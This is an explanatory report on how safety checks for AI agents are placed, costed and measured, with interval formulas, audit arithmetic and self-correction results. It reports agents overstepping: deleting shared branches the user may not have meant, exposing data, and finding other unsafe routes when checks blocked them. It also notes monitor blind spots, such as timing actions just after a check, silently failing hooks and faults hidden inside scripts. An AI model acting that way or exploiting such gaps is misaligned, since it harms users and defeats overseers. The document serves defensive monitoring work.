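# Token cost and reliability in safety checks on AI agents: frequent cheap checks or rare thorough review

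## How agents are checked and how the checks are measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send requests to other systems. The model reads its context (the instructions plus everything that has happened so far), chooses an action, receives the result and repeats these steps until the task is finished. An action is one thing the agent does through a tool. The trajectory is the ordered record of the run's instructions, reasoning, actions and results.

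Any step of an agent's loop can do damage, so developers check the steps. They might ask a model a short question before every action, run one long review of the finished trajectory, or combine the two. The best mix depends on how often each kind of check misses danger, how often it raises a false alarm, and what it costs to run.

Checking agents became more urgent in 2026 because they were running for longer and doing more consequential things. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports second-hand that tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. It also mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. The older safeguard was to have a person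 approve each command. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that this stopped working for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because waiting for approval held up the work once sessions lasted for hours or ran in parallel.

### Where a check can sit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on a codebase. Some exist only on one developer's machine and some on a server that the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion could not be undone.

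Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* breaks such a run into steps. The model receives the task along with descriptions of its tools. It requests a command that lists the branches, and the software around the model runs the command and returns the list. The model then requests the deletion, and the software runs that too. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool request. This run has two important actions, but a harder job can chain dozens. Because the model only requests actions and ordinary software carries them out, a check can intervene between the request and its execution.

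Claude Code lets developers attach checks, which it calls hooks, at fixed points in the loop, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* sets out what a check at each point can do:

- Before an action, a check can block it. The model sees the refusal and the reason, and can try something else. Here the branches survive.
- After an action, a check can no longer prevent it. It can warn the model, which might then try to restore the branches, and a check that runs after a batch of actions can halt the loop before the next step.
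- At the end of a turn, a check can refuse to let the agent stop and send it back to work. (A turn here means everything from the user's message to the finished answer. Anthropic's page on the loop uses the same word for a single round trip with a tool.)
- At the end of the run, a check can only report.

Checks on agents divide mainly into those that can block an action and those that report on it afterwards. A report is still useful when someone can reverse the damage or when the developer wants to find a pattern across many runs, but it does little for a team that has lost its only copy of a branch.

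Some designs give up blocking individual actions to save time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a lightweight safety framework for agents, places its runtime check just before the agent's final reply, on the ground that checking after every tool call would noticeably slow the interaction. That seems reasonable for an agent whose main risk is what it tells the user, but in the branch example the check would come after the deletion had already run.

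A check that can block an agent's actions also has to fail safely. By default, if a checking script in Claude Code crashes or times out, the action usually goes ahead, so a mistyped file path can disable the check without warning. Developers can set the script to block on failure instead. They can also run it in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait, but then it can't block the action.

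What a check can observe also depends on where it is placed. *guardscope* (2026) identifies 15 paths that an agent's actions can take and works out which of them are covered by each of eight designs for placing a control. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, observes nearly every action by the agent's processes, but its records omit the content of those actions and include activity from unrelated programs. A control at the tool call can read the full command, but if the command starts a script, the control may not see what the script does next.

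### What does the checking

The simplest checker is a fixed rule in code. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a script that blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The rule uses no tokens and runs almost instantly, but it would block `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which probably just deletes temporary files. It would also let through `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf`, and a command to delete remote branches.

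A self-check prompts the agent's own model to judge its planned or finished work, for instance by asking "Has the user authorised this deletion?" Self-checks are easy to build, and the model already has the whole context. The risk is that the misreading that led to an action will also lead the model to approve it.

A monitor is a separate model or classifier that judges the agent's actions or trajectory. *AgentTrust* (2026) contrasts monitors of actions with moderators of text such as Llama Guard, a family of small models that sort text into hazard categories. Given a command that erases an entire disk, a text moderator reacts to the surrounding words rather than to the fact that the command can't be undone. Monitors vary in how much work they do. In Claude Code, a developer can send one question to a model, with a default time limit of 30 seconds, or start a second agent that opens files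 and investigates before it decides, with a default limit of 60 seconds.

The distinction between a self-check and a monitor is less clear when a developer uses another copy of the agent's model as the monitor. The copy has the same training, so it may well miss the same problems. Failures that several checks share are called correlated misses. Because of them, adding or repeating checks catches fewer problems than it would if the checks were independent.

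A human reviewer may know things that appear nowhere in the trajectory, such as that a colleague still needs one of the branches. But reviewers can also develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic describes as people no longer looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Prompts therefore rarely change what happens, though this doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were presumably harmless.

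Any of these checkers can read a small or large part of an agent's trajectory. *AIR* (2026), a paper on how agents can respond to safety incidents, distinguishes methods that enforce rules on intermediate steps from methods that analyse complete trajectories. A thorough review is an expensive check of the second kind, in which a model or a person reasons at length about much or all of a trajectory. The argument for it is that a plan can do serious harm even when each step looks plausible alone.

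### Misses and false alarms

A check can go wrong in two ways, and because dangerous actions are rare, the two kinds of error behave very differently. Take an invented example in which an agent performs 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and a check examines every one:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless actions | 20 | 978 | 998 |
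| Total | 21 | 979 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, which here is 1 of 2, or 50%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so it is also 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check flags, which here is 20 of 998, or about 2%.

Even with a false-positive rate of 2%, only one of the 21 alarms is real, because only two of the 1,000 actions are dangerous. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This check is right about 979 of the 1,000 actions (97.9%), while a check that never flagged anything would be right about 998 (99.8%) and miss both dangerous ones. A claim about a check therefore needs to include how often it catches dangerous actions, how often it flags safe ones, and roughly how common dangerous actions are where it will run.

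Telling a monitor to block whenever in doubt will usually make it catch more dangerous actions but also stop more harmless ones. Two monitors are therefore hard to compare unless the tester holds either the rate of dangerous actions caught or the rate of harmless actions stopped equal, and compares the other.

The miss rate is harder to measure because real dangerous actions are scarce. Anthropic measured its own monitor's false positives on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. To measure misses, it had 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, plus 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Each of the 52 cases shifts the miss rate by almost two percentage points. Synthetic cases give steadier numbers, but they may not resemble the mistakes agents make in practice.

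### What a check costs

A check uses tokens, adds delay and can raise false alarms that have to be handled. Tokens are the small units of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and write. Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the company's most capable model at $10 and $50. In both cases, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

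Cached input is text that a model has already processed and the provider has stored for reuse. It costs a tenth of the normal input price on GPT-6 Astra and most of Anthropic's models, and a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Storing the text costs slightly more than an ordinary first read (1.25 times the input price at Anthropic, for five minutes of storage), so caching saves money only when the model reads the same text again soon afterwards. A self-check can usually get this saving because the agent's model has just read the trajectory, whereas a different model has to process it from scratch the first time.

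Anthropic gives an example of an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50 without caching. Now add one check in which the same model reads 50,000 tokens of trajectory and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning:

- If the model reads the text afresh, the reading costs 20 cents and the reasoning 2 cents.
- If the text is in the cache, the reading costs 1 cent and the reasoning is still 2 cents.
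- If the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reads the text afresh instead, the reading costs half a cent and the reasoning a twentieth of a cent.

The choice of model and the state of the cache can affect the cost of a check more than whether the checker reasons before it answers. A one-word verdict saves little if a large model has to process the whole input without a cache.

Delay, or latency, is the time the agent spends waiting for a verdict. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a faster monitor, notes that checks in which a language model works through the trajectory history often take several seconds per step, and that inference takes more compute as the trajectory lengthens. At three seconds each, checks on 200 actions would add ten minutes to a run. A review after the run doesn't delay the agent, but it can't block any of the agent's actions.

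How much work a false alarm creates depends on who deals with it. In the system Anthropic describes, the refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to about one retry. False alarms that people handle take much more work. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, someone with knowledge of the field has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment. They compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. If the same happens in agent monitoring, a high false-positive rate will make the whole system miss more real problems, because reviewers who have stopped reading flags won't act on the correct ones.

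### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

"Reliable" can mean that an agent finishes its task correctly or that it avoids causing harm along the way, and an agent can do one without the other. An agent that deletes every old branch in a repository, including one with a colleague's unfinished work, passes a test that checks only whether the old branches are gone. An agent that refuses to touch the repository causes no harm but fails the task.

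*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety requirement. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks a requirement in 30 of those 80, its success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 50%.

The review by Dantas and colleagues includes a result from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions. A check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A recall of 94% would look excellent in a table like the one above, so this result is a reason to score whole tasks as well as single actions. Dantas and colleagues caution that it comes from a single study and needs replication,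 and they give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims.

Much of the research on models that check their own work measures only the first kind of reliability, whether the final answer was right. Such studies can show whether a prompt to double-check raises or lowers the number of correct answers, but not whether the same prompt would have stopped the agent from deleting the branches. Measuring that requires test cases that include dangerous actions and a count of how many of those actions the check let through.

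## What calculation says about how often and how deeply to check

A developer who knows roughly how many tokens a check uses and how often it misses problems can partly calculate how often to run it. The answer depends heavily on whether a check that misses a problem once will keep missing it, which recall doesn't measure.

### How the cost of reading grows

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the trajectory. A monitor that rereads the whole trajectory at every step reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million input tokens. A single review at the end reads 100,000. For a run of n steps, the monitor reads (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the final review, so the gap grows as runs get longer. At 100 steps, the monitor reads 10.1 million tokens and the final review reads 200,000.

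Caching removes most of this difference. At each check only the latest 2,000 tokens are new, and the provider bills the rest at the cached rate. If that rate is a tenth of the normal price, the 2.45 million repeated tokens cost as much as 245,000 ordinary ones, and the 100,000 new tokens bring the total to 345,000. Some discounts are larger. Cached text costs a twentieth of the normal price on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

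| What the checker reads in a 50-step run | Cost in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectory at every step, no caching | 2,550,000 |
| Whole trajectory at every step, cached text at 1/10 of the price | 345,000 |
| Whole trajectory at every step, cached text at 1/20 | 222,500 |
| Whole trajectory at every step, cached text at 1/40 | 161,250 |
| Latest 10,000 tokens at every step, no caching | 480,000 |
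| Whole trajectory every ten steps, no caching | 300,000 |
| Whole trajectory once, at the end | 100,000 |

The cached figures leave out the charge for storing new text, which adds 25,000 to each of them at Anthropic's rate for five-minute storage.

Showing the monitor only the latest 10,000 tokens costs more than twice as much as showing it everything from a cache, if cached tokens are billed at a twentieth of the full price. The cache stores a prompt from its beginning, and the beginning of a sliding window changes at almost every step, so the window is billed at full price each time.

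Caching makes rereading cheaper, but its total cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. If cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, checking every step costs about 2.2 times as much as one final review in a 50-step run, and about 13.5 times as much in a 500-step run.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of tokens an agent itself reads grows in the same way if it replays its full history at each step. If each call receives only the earlier results it needs, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a test with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 linked maths problems, replaying the history took 35,124 input tokens per chain and got every link right in 65 of 70 chains. The selective version took 3,217 tokens and got every link right in all 70, but it also had a verifier, so the better result may not come from the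 shorter input. In a maths chain it is obvious which earlier answers each step needs, but a safety monitor isn't told which earlier steps matter. For example, the sentence that forbids a deletion might be 40 steps back.

The choice of model can matter more than all of this. At Anthropic's prices, Haiku 5.5 can reread the whole 50-step trajectory at every step, without a cache, for about 26 cents. One final reading by Opus 5.5 costs 40 cents, or 20 cents if the review can wait for batch processing. But Haiku's price rises fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so the same checks in a 100-step run would cost about $4.

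### The best interval between checks

Suppose a check costs c and the developer runs it every n steps. Faults start at random, at a rate of λ per step. A fault here is something that keeps doing harm until a check catches it, such as a script that copies a few more customer records into a public folder at every step. Each step with an undetected fault costs h. The check has recall r, and for now assume that its misses are independent, so if one check misses a fault, the next still has probability r of catching it.

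Checking costs c/n per step. To find the cost of the harm, start with how long a fault lasts. On average it begins halfway between two checks, so it runs for n/2 steps before the first check that could catch it. Catching it takes 1/r checks on average, which means 1/r − 1 further intervals after that first check. The fault therefore runs for n/2 + n(1/r − 1) steps, or n(1/r − 1/2). Multiplying by the fault rate and the harm per step, and adding the cost of checking, gives:

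cost per step = c/n + λhn(1/r − 1/2)

A longer interval saves on checks but lets faults run for longer. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

best n = √[c / (λh(1/r − 1/2))]

At that interval, the cost per step is 2√[cλh(1/r − 1/2)]. The fault rate λ and the harm per step h are the same whichever check the developer picks, so the check with the lower value of c(1/r − 1/2) has the lower cost per step.

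Recall has surprisingly little effect in this formula. Raising it from 60% to 95% cuts 1/r − 1/2 from 1.17 to 0.55, so the better check is worth using only if it takes less than about 2.1 times as many tokens.

Suppose a fault starts once in 1,000 steps on average and does $1 of harm per step. The cheap check costs $0.002 and has 60% recall. The thorough check costs $0.05 and has 95% recall. The recall figures are invented, but the prices are realistic. On Haiku 5.5, $0.002 pays for reading 15,000 uncached tokens and writing 1,000. On Opus 5.5, $0.05 pays for reading 100,000 cached tokens and writing 1,500.

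| | Cheap check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|
| c(1/r − 1/2) | $0.0023 | $0.0276 |
| Best interval from the formula | 1.3 steps | 9.5 steps |
| Interval in whole steps | every step | every 10 steps |
| Total cost per step | $0.0032 | $0.0105 |

The cheap check does about three times better than the thorough review, even though it misses 40% of the faults present each time it runs, because it runs again at the next step. After five checks, only about 1% of faults remain undetected.

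A rough estimate of the fault rate is enough. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, and the estimate would have to be off by a factor of four to cause that error, because the best interval depends on the square root of the fault rate.

Checking less often saves money only if part of each check's cost doesn't depend on how much has happened since the last one. Rereading old text, reading the monitor's instructions and pausing the agent all add costs to each check. But if a check read only the new text and had no other costs, running it half as often would save nothing, because each check would have twice as much to read. Zhao and colleagues reach the same result in their model, where the best interval is one step when a check's cost is proportional to the length of the segment it covers.

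### Older versions of the same problem

For a check that never misses, 1/r − 1/2 equals 1/2 and the best interval becomes √(2c/(λh)). Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives a formula of the same form for how often a long computer job should save its state so that it can restart after a failure. The interval is √(2TₛT_f), where Tₛ is the time a save takes and T_f is the average time between failures. At an installation Young knew, jobs failed roughly every 15 hours and a save took 15 seconds, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used the formula for fifty years.

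The two formulas match because the average loss in both cases is half an interval. But Young assumed that someone notices a failure almost immediately, so the loss is the work done since the last save. A fault in an agent's run may give no sign until a check finds it, so the loss is the harm done between the fault and the check.

That is closer to the inspection policies that Barlow and Proschan studied in the 1960s for machines whose failures can go unnoticed. *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* defines these models as ones in which only an inspection reveals a failure, and treats the work of Barlow and his co-authors as the classical case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimises the same sum as the formula above, the cost of checking plus the expected loss from an undetected failure, but lets the frequency of checks vary over time.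 This matters for agents because some parts of a run are riskier than others. Under the square-root rule, if faults are four times as common while an agent edits a live database, the developer should check twice as often during that work. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* extends the theory to inspections that take time and can miss a failure.

The closest precedent for choosing between cheap and thorough checks comes from supercomputing, where cosmic rays and other causes can corrupt data without stopping the program. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) assumes that errors occur at random and that detectors miss them independently. It ranks detectors by r/(2 − r) divided by c, where r is the fraction of errors a detector catches and c is its cost, with the highest value ranked best. Ranking by the lowest c(1/r − 1/2) gives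 the same order, since 1/r − 1/2 equals (2 − r)/(2r).

In their design, the program runs a check that catches every error before each save, so that it doesn't save corrupted data. Cheaper checks that miss some errors can go in between. They are worth including only if r/(2 − r), divided by the cheaper check's cost as a fraction of the combined cost of the perfect check and the save, is greater than 2. Suppose the perfect check and the save together cost $0.05, and the cheaper check has the cost and recall of the cheap one above. The result is then about 10.7, and the formulas give an optimum of about five cheap checks between each pair of perfect ones. This lowers the overhead by about 11% compared with using perfect checks alone, a modest gain given that the extra checks are 25 times cheaper.

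Zhao and colleagues tested an interval rule of this kind on a language model. When a check failed, the agent returned to the last accepted state and redid the whole segment. A fault therefore loses a full interval of work instead of half of one, and the factor of 2 in Young's formula disappears. The task was a chain of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers, and GPT-6 Astra made an error at 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The formula gave an interval of four steps between checks. On 100 new chains, this policy used the least compute of those that met the target of 90% success. It failed once and used as much compute as predicted. When the researchers set the compute for a check at 1, 4 and 16 model calls, the intervals that used the least compute, of those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, also as predicted.

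These results support the arithmetic, but the checker was an ordinary program that made no mistakes, and the researchers assigned its price. None of this is true of a monitor that looks for dangerous actions.

How often to check also depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should stop and ask its user for confirmation. In a 16-step image-editing task, it finds that the best schedule asks at nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, but only once, at the end, if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time.

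### When a check keeps missing the same faults

The cheap check won its threefold victory because of the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose instead that the 40% of faults it misses are ones it can't detect at all, perhaps because the damage happens inside a script that the check never opens. Running the check again then achieves nothing for those faults, and each one keeps doing harm until the run ends. If L steps remain when a fault starts, the formula becomes:

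cost per step = c/n + λh[rn/2 + (1 − r)L]

The developer can't reduce the last part, λh(1 − r)L, by changing the interval. With 200 steps still to run, each undetectable fault does $200 of harm. For the cheap check this comes to 8 cents per step, much more than the other parts. For the thorough check it comes to 1 cent, and the checks themselves and the faults they catch late add about another cent. The cheap check now costs about 8 cents per step in total and the thorough one about 2 cents, which reverses the earlier result. The thorough check is the better choice once more than about 23 steps remain.

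The result changes even if only some of the misses are of this kind. Suppose the cheap check can never detect one fault in ten but catches the rest often enough to keep its overall recall at 60%. It still costs about 2.3 cents per step, slightly more than the thorough check costs in its worst case, where it can never detect any of the faults it misses.

A cheap check with a reported recall of 60% could do better or worse than rare thorough review, depending on whether its misses are independent. A developer can test this by planting known faults and running the check on each one several times. If misses are independent, the share of faults missed by every pass should fall from 40% after one pass to 16% after two and 6.4% after three. If it stays near 40%, the extra passes catch almost nothing new. The passes should come at different points in the agent's run, as they would in use, because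 repeated checks of identical text may give the same answer simply because the input hasn't changed.

Zhao and colleagues give the theory for running several checks on one step, where the agent proceeds only if all of them accept it. When misses are independent, each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by the chance of accepting a wrong step divided by the chance of accepting a right one. If a check accepts 40% of wrong steps and 98% of right ones, each pass cuts the odds to about 41% of what they were. When misses are correlated, the calculation must use the measured probability that all the checks accept a wrong step together. If the checks always agree, that probability is the same for five checks as for one.

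The arithmetic test also gives some reason to doubt independence. GPT-6 Astra's errors were much more common at some points in the chains than at others, and the researchers say a single error rate doesn't describe the data. These were the model's own mistakes, not a monitor's misses, but a monitor built on a similar model may well have trouble in the same places.

The value of a second check depends on its recall on the faults that the first check misses. A monitor that catches 90% of all faults adds nothing if the first check misses only faults in the remaining 10%, while a crude rule that catches 20% could be valuable if that 20% includes the faults the first check misses.

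### How false alarms accumulate

Checking more often also creates more false alarms. If a check flags 0.4% of harmless actions and false alarms are independent, a run of 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) and an average of 0.8. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since an unusual but harmless project may trigger the same mistaken flag repeatedly. Clustering doesn't change the average, but fewer runs get any false alarms and those that do get several.

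In the interval formula, c should be the price of the check plus the false-positive rate times the cost of handling one false alarm. If the agent can simply try another way for 2 cents, a false-positive rate of 0.4% adds less than a hundredth of a cent to each check. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time on each false alarm, the same rate adds 2 cents. That makes the $0.002 check eleven times as expensive, and the best interval between checks grows from one step to about four.

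Suppose the thorough check also raises false alarms 0.4% of the time. If each false alarm costs $5 and misses are independent, the cheap check costs about 1.0 cents per step and the thorough one about 1.2 cents, so the cheap check loses most of its threefold advantage. The thorough check becomes the better choice once a false alarm costs more than about $10. Token prices have little effect on this part of the comparison, so a developer who counts only tokens will check too often.

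Repeating checks on the same action has a similar effect. A monitor that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions would block nearly 10% if it ran five times with independent errors and any one flag stopped the agent. If the errors were fully correlated, it would still block only 2%, but the four extra runs would catch no more dangerous actions.

### What a random audit can find

A developer can look for faults that the routine check never sees by giving a thorough review to a random share of the activity it didn't flag. This is a random audit. If the audit samples a share s of the activity and the review has recall r, each occurrence of a fault has a chance of s × r of coming to light. The number of occurrences needed for a probability p of finding at least one is:

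N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − sr)

With 5% sampling and 80% recall, each occurrence of a recurring fault has a 4% chance of being found, and it takes about 74 occurrences to have a 95% chance of finding one. Doubling the sample to 10% reduces this to 36, while raising recall to 100% at 5% sampling reduces it only to 59. A developer will therefore usually find recurring faults sooner by sampling more than by reviewing more deeply, as long as the review can detect the fault at all.

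Auditing a sample of runs is cheap but slow. If a final review costs 40 cents, sampling one run in 20 costs an average of 2 cents per run. But if the fault appears in only one run in 1,000, those 74 occurrences take 74,000 runs. The audit finds its first case after 25 occurrences on average. Each undetectable fault in the worked example did $200 of harm, so a developer would lose about $5,000 on average before that discovery. The audit is worth the money if the discovery leads to a rule or a better monitor that stops all later cases. A fault that can destroy a company's records the first time it appears needs a different kind of protection.

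An audit that finds no faults also gives an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If a review would catch 80% of faults of a given kind and finds none in 1,000 randomly chosen runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than roughly four runs in 1,000 contain one. This applies only to faults the reviewer can detect. If the reviewer and the routine check both miss a kind of fault entirely, no sample is large enough to reveal it, so it matters how often people and classifiers miss the same faults.

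### Where the interval model fails

The interval formula assumes that faults arrive at random and at a steady rate. Young knew this was a simplification even for computer jobs. He observed that failures cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". An agent that has misread its instructions will also tend to produce several faults close together. The assumption fails completely if an agent, or an attacker who has planted instructions for it, knows when the checks happen and acts just after one. Random timing makes that harder, and *Optimum Checking Schedules* gives a schedule for the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown.

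The formula also treats the token cost and recall of a check as constant. In a real run, the token cost rises as the trajectory gets longer. Recall might rise because there is more evidence to find, or fall because the evidence is easier to overlook in more text. Harm also doesn't always accumulate evenly. For example, leaked passwords may cause no damage for a week and then a great deal in an hour.

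But the formula is least useful for actions that can't be undone. It assumes harm builds up until a check stops it, whereas deleting the only copy of a branch does all its harm at once. More frequent checks don't help unless one comes before the deletion. Althoubi (2026) adds in *Look Before You Leap* that a wrong command can fail silently, with a plausible result and no error message, so the agent may not know there is anything to repair.

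*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) raises the same concern about agents that operate a desktop computer and might delete a file. It compared a plain verifier that judged only the outcome with one that intervened every five steps. With the five-step verifier, task success rose from 23.4% to 24.3% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 46.1% to 46.9% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. These small differences could be noise, and they measure finished tasks, not prevented damage. Checking every five steps could still leave four steps between a deletion and the next check.

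Before an irreversible action runs, the developer has to decide how deeply to check it. The expected saving from a check is the probability that the action is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the check's recall. If one branch deletion in 500 is wrong and destroys $5,000 worth of work, the expected loss is $10 per deletion. The cheap check from the earlier example would save $6 of that and the thorough one $9.50, so the thorough check saves an extra $3.50 for an extra 4.8 cents. An action with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 of harm has an expected loss of only a tenth of a cent, and even the cheap check costs more than it could save.

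*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing how deeply to check in a chain of agents, where each stage works on the previous stage's output. A deeper check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the expected loss it prevents. In this model, though, the check catches only errors that a stage inherits, not new ones the stage makes afterwards. If each stage makes a new error 2% of the time, raising the check's recall from 60% to 95% lowers the long-run share of corrupted outputs only from 3.3% to 2.1%. To get below 2%, the developer would have to improve the agents or check each stage's output before anything acts on it.

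## Experiments with prompts that ask a model to check itself

The cheap check in the worked examples had an invented recall of 60%. In practice, the cheapest check a developer can add is a sentence such as "Before acting, confirm that this is authorised and reversible." Developers can use a sentence like this in three ways:

- As a standing reminder, it sits in the agent's instructions for the whole run. It adds about 20 tokens and no extra calls to the model.
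- As a question before an action, it makes the model give a verdict before the software carries the action out. This takes an extra call each time.
- As a request to review finished work, it comes once the agent has a result, which the model can then keep or revise.

Experiments that ask a model to review its finished work mostly use maths and question answering. Several recent experiments give agents with tools a reminder or a question before an action and count the harmful actions the agents take.

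### Early results and newer models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models had difficulty correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result, and that trying sometimes lowered their accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer also led to worse performance. This may be because the challenge suggests a mistake, which leads the model to change a right answer. Some later prompts are designed to avoid this. The one in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to assume neither that the answer is correct nor that it is wrong.

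Also in 2023, Xie and colleagues proposed Self-Reminder, a standing reminder to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one sentence before the user's request and another after it tell the model to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. The reminder is about what the model writes and names no particular danger.

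Models still turn right answers into wrong ones when they review their work. *MatSciBench* (2025) asked five models without extended reasoning to correct their answers to materials science problems. The models improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. When a right answer became wrong, it was usually (69.6% of cases) because the model had found a problem that didn't exist.

Some newer models do better. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when a simulator's error undermines a research recommendation based on that simulator. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its choices, it corrected 31 errors and introduced 10. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. A developer therefore can't assume that a review prompt that helps one model will help a closely related one.

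### What a review adds for its tokens

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, compared several ways of using extra tokens on an agent's answers. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning switched off. It answered HotPotQA questions, which often need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and solved school maths problems from GSM8K. For claims from FEVER, it judged whether Wikipedia evidence supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle it. Simhadri ran each method three times, using 500 questions each from HotPotQA and FEVER and 1,015 from GSM8K.

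The baseline agent works through each question once. In answer revision, the same model then reads the trajectory and keeps or rewrites the answer, without further tool use. Reflexion gives the agent up to seven attempts, and after a failed attempt the model criticises its work and plans the next. The other two methods run the agent three times. Majority voting takes the most common answer, while synthesis uses another call to read all three trajectories and settle on an answer.

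| Accuracy (tokens per question) | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| Answer revision | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Reflexion | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |
| Majority voting | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| Synthesis | 42.8% (35,398) | 66.7% (15,037) | 87.7% (13,945) |

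Answer revision raised accuracy on the maths problems by ten points, using 28% more tokens, but had very little effect on the other two benchmarks. The trajectory for a maths problem already contains everything the model needs to spot a mistake. On HotPotQA, the agent had often failed to find the facts it needed, and rereading the trajectory can't supply them.

Reflexion's results are too optimistic because Simhadri stopped each run as soon as the answer matched the answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have. Stopping there also meant that Reflexion could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even with this help, many of its retries were wasted. Simhadri's analysis labelled 84 of the 97 most expensive failures on FEVER as stuck on the same answer.

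Simhadri also used the token logs to estimate how the methods would compare on equal total token budgets, assuming that each method started with the questions on which it used the fewest tokens. The single pass did best on small budgets. Reflexion led on the two Wikipedia benchmarks only at about five times the baseline's tokens per question. In real use, no one knows in advance which questions will need the fewest tokens, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

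The paper doesn't count how many correct answers each method changed to wrong ones, but its figures for one HotPotQA run give some idea. The baseline solved 8 questions that answer revision got wrong, and answer revision solved 12 that the baseline got wrong. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs.

### Checking everything, checking selectively or thinking longer

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) did count the correct answers that verification spoiled. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had up to 4,096 tokens for a first attempt. In a verification call, the model had to devise at least two checks of its answer and change the answer only if they failed. One policy verified every answer. A selective policy used a small trained classifier to predict whether verification would fix the answer, and verified only if so. A third skipped verification and allowed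 the first attempt 8,192 tokens.

| Benchmark | Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Short first attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| | Always verify | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| | Verify selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |
| GSM8K | Short first attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | none |
| | Always verify | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
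| | Verify selectively | 94.5% | 1,335 | none |
| | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | none |
| CommonsenseQA | Short first attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | none |
| | Always verify | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |

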